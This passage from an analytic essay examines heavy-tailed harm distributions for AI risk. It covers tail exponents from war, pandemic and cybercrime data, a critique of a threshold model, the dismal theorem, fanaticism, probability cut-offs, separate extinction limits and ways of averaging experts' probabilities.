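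For wars, the estimates agree more closely. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years and found exponents of 0.63 to 0.67. With death tolls scaled up to today's population, their shadow mean for large conflicts was 36.9 million deaths, about twice the average in the data. Raising the population cap from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increased the shadow mean to 40.4 million.

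Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, warns that such scaling assumes a larger population brings proportionally more violence, even in countries far from the fighting. Using unscaled battle deaths, he still found an exponent of about 0.53 for the 51 largest wars between 1823 and 2003. The two analyses used different data and definitions, so finding an exponent well below 1 in both is better evidence than either result alone.

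The exponent depends on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives exponents equivalent to 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars, but about 1.5 for individual attacks within a war. An analyst could therefore find an infinite mean by counting campaigns and a finite one by counting attacks. Analysts would face the same choice if criminals used an AI model in thousands of linked cyberattacks.

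Estimates of the tail exponent for cybercrime losses conflict. Chen and Wang cite exponents of 0.6 to 0.7, which imply an infinite mean, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also finds infinite-mean losses in most business sectors between 2008 and 2020. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) finds an exponent of 1.24 in 60,985 complaints to the French Gendarmerie, and concludes that the mean is finite and the risk insurable.

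The stated range of 1.21 to 1.26 is narrow, but it shows only how much the estimate changes when random tenths of the data are left out. A second method gave a range of about 0.73 to 1.8, which includes values that imply an infinite mean. The data may also be incomplete, because the Gendarmerie mainly serves rural areas and the outskirts of towns, so its records probably miss many of the largest corporate losses.

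Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains how power laws can arise from ordinary growth. If an epidemic's growth rate follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, its death toll follows a power law. This means an outbreak has the same chance of growing tenfold whatever size it has already reached. If that chance is 10% or more, the mean death toll is infinite. Heavy tails are therefore plausible for harms that copy themselves, such as pathogens and self-spreading malware, but not for an attack on one building.

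*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that no dataset can prove that a mean is infinite. For AI, it would be reasonable to treat tail exponents both above and below 1 as possible.

### Perrier's threshold model

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive a heavy tail for AI directly. The paper describes a system with a control parameter, such as the computing power used in training, that varies at random. The system does no harm until the parameter crosses a critical threshold, at which point the system jumps to a new state and causes a loss. Perrier argues that, in this model, the chance of an extremely large loss is nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

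The paper uses no data on AI, and it assumes the threshold, the jump and the possibility of unlimited losses. It does show that if every loss requires crossing the threshold, a large loss is no more likely than a crossing. The stronger claims have a gap, because the main theorem requires the distance past the threshold needed for a given loss to shrink towards zero as losses grow, but in a later formula that distance increases. Under the later formula, a large loss requires going far past the threshold, and the tail of the loss distribution is Pareto-like only if the control parameter already has a suitably heavy tail. The paper is therefore not evidence that AI harms follow a power law, and it gives no estimate of a.

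### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar infinity in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he noted that scientists must estimate the range of possible outcomes from limited data, which leaves a heavy tail of terrible ones. He combined this with a standard economic assumption that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these assumptions, the value of a dollar in the worst futures rises faster than their probability falls, so society should be willing to sacrifice an unlimited amount today to have slightly more in those futures. Weitzman called this the *dismal theorem*. Capping how bad the worst outcome can be makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

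William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail must be sufficiently heavy, and the value of extra consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition had absurd consequences, since it would justify spending nearly all the world's income to remove a tiny chance of a killer asteroid.

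Nordhaus's reply holds for deaths, since expected deaths are finite if the population is finite and each death has the same weight. But Weitzman's practical warning still applies, because the total in the a = 0.5 system depends on the cap. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, contrast AI with a bridge, whose collapse will not kill a billion people. AI developers don't know of a comparable limit, and some of them discuss human extinction as a possible outcome.

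### Limiting the weight of large harms

A developer could stop the tail from dominating by using a severity weight that levels off, such as

w(x) = x / (1 + x/k)

If k is one million deaths, the weight is close to x for small harms and never exceeds one million. The total for the running example is then about 1 + 9.9 + 9.9 = 20.8, and the largest catastrophe accounts for 48% of it instead of 99%.

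This breaks scale consistency, because the weight is not a power of x. Suppose System A has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people and System B a 0.2% chance of killing 10 million. A scores 909 and B scores 1,818. If every death toll is ten times higher, A scores 5,000 and B only 1,980, so the ranking reverses. Because a billion deaths get less than 1% more weight than 100 million, the rule also ranks a 99% chance of a billion deaths as less bad than the certainty of 100 million, a ranking few people would accept.

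A power weight x^α with a small exponent keeps scale consistency, and its average is finite for a Pareto tail with exponent a whenever α is below a. The square root (α = 0.5) would work for a pandemic exponent of 0.62. But it counts one disaster with 10,000 deaths the same as 100 disasters with one death each, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. It would also have to be replaced with a smaller power if new data lowered the estimate of a to 0.5 or less, and an estimate of how common disasters are is a poor reason to change how much each death matters.

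### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a rule *fanatical* if it lets even the tiniest chance of a large enough outcome outweigh a certain, moderate one. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), show how hard fanaticism is to avoid. Applied to harms, their argument starts with a certain, moderate harm and repeatedly makes it slightly less likely but vastly larger. Each step seems to make the prospect worse. If every step does, then the final prospect, an almost negligible chance of an unimaginable harm, must be worse than the harm at the start.

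There are two ways to reject that conclusion. One is to say, as the levelling-off weight implies, that at some step a vastly larger harm doesn't make up for a slight fall in probability. The other is to deny that if B is worse than A and C is worse than B, then C must be worse than A.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) identifies further problems with rejecting fanaticism. Someone who rejects it must either be extremely sensitive to small differences in probability or make inconsistent judgements about choices with the same structure, such as two choices that differ only in scale. Scale consistency therefore gives some support to fanaticism, which is awkward for anyone who values such consistency but finds fanaticism absurd.

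The problem is much milder for a developer that counts only people now alive. Starting from 1,000 deaths, seven tenfold increases reach the whole population, so the sequence stops long before the probability becomes negligible. A 1 in a trillion chance of extinction is then too small to affect any ordinary decision. If the developer also counted 10 quadrillion future people, the same chance would be equivalent to 10,000 expected deaths, about ten times the total in the running example.

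### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler response is to ignore any scenario below a chosen probability. A cut-off of 1 in 10,000 a year removes the largest catastrophe from the running example and leaves 11 expected deaths. But, as with limits on separate pathways, the result depends on how the analyst divides the scenarios. A catastrophe with a 0.1% chance each year would be ignored if it were listed as 20 variants at 0.005% each. The result also depends on the period. A catastrophe with a 0.001% chance each year falls below the cut-off, but its chance over a century is about 0.1%, which is above 1 in 10,000.

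Applying the cut-off to the exceedance curve avoids the first problem, because the curve adds up all the variants. For the a = 0.5 system, the results are:

| Cases ignored | Expected deaths a year from the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 17,888 |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 years | 999 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 years | 99 |

Like VaR, this rule is scale-consistent. A related measure, *range value at risk*, averages the VaR between two confidence levels. Chen and Wang list it among the measures that remain useful when the mean is infinite. Either method would suit a developer that wants a stable figure for ordinary risks, but both fail as measures of total risk because they give the same answer whether the cases they ignore kill 100 million people or everyone.

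### Extinction as a separate category

A developer could instead set one limit for extinction and another for all other harms. Anthropic's misalignment estimate combines harms of all sizes, so a reader can't tell how much of the total comes from extinction. Two limits would make this visible, and would also suit people who give extinction more weight than its death toll alone would imply.

If the extinction limit is 1 in 10 million a year, the a = 0.5 system exceeds it by a factor of 11. Its other harms still add up to 8,944 expected deaths, about 65% of them from catastrophes that kill more than a billion people. A separate limit therefore takes only extinction out of the total, and the largest remaining catastrophes still dominate it. The developer must also decide how to classify a catastrophe that leaves a few million survivors who might not recover.

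Two limits are enough to accept or reject a system, but choosing between two acceptable systems requires deciding how many additional deaths a given reduction in extinction risk is worth. If reducing extinction risk always took priority, a developer would have to accept a million additional deaths to lower the yearly chance of extinction from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 11 million. That reduction saves an average of 73 people alive today. The developer could justify the trade only by placing an enormous value on humanity's future, and it would have to state that value.

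Nobody can verify a probability of 1 in 10 million for an event that has never happened. Collman and colleagues still want developers to publish estimates, including for dangers the developers have not identified, but a developer whose estimate falls just under the limit could hardly claim to have shown that it complies.

### Averaging experts' probabilities

Any estimate of the tail will depend on experts who disagree, and the method of averaging their estimates can affect the result more than their knowledge does. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of the 100-million-death catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100 million. The *arithmetic mean* adds the two probabilities and divides by two. The *geometric mean* multiplies them and takes the square root.

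| Method | Combined probability | Total expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | About 1 in 20,000 | About 5,010 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 1 million | 111 |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. If the less worried expert lowered her estimate to 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change. Under the geometric mean, the same revision would cut the catastrophe's contribution from 100 deaths to one, and an estimate of zero would remove it. Supporters of geometric averaging like that it limits the influence of one alarmist, but it also lets one confident sceptic greatly reduce the total.

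The arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates is better justified for calculating expected harm. If each expert is equally likely to be right, it equals the probability of the catastrophe. It also adds up correctly across pathways. Suppose one expert gives a 0.01% chance to a pandemic and 0.0001% to a cyberattack, and the other gives the reverse. Both put the total at 0.0101%. The arithmetic means for the two pathways add up to the same figure, but the geometric means are 0.001% each and add up to 0.002%, about a fifth of it.

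The same choice between geometric and arithmetic means arises for the whole tail. Suppose one expert thinks a is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 1.5, and both accept a 1% chance of at least 100 deaths. The geometric mean of their exceedance curves is the curve for a = 1, which gives 19 expected deaths a year. The arithmetic mean gives about 8,945. Averaging the exponents therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of more than 400 compared with the arithmetic mean of the curves, though an analyst may think of it as a neutral compromise.
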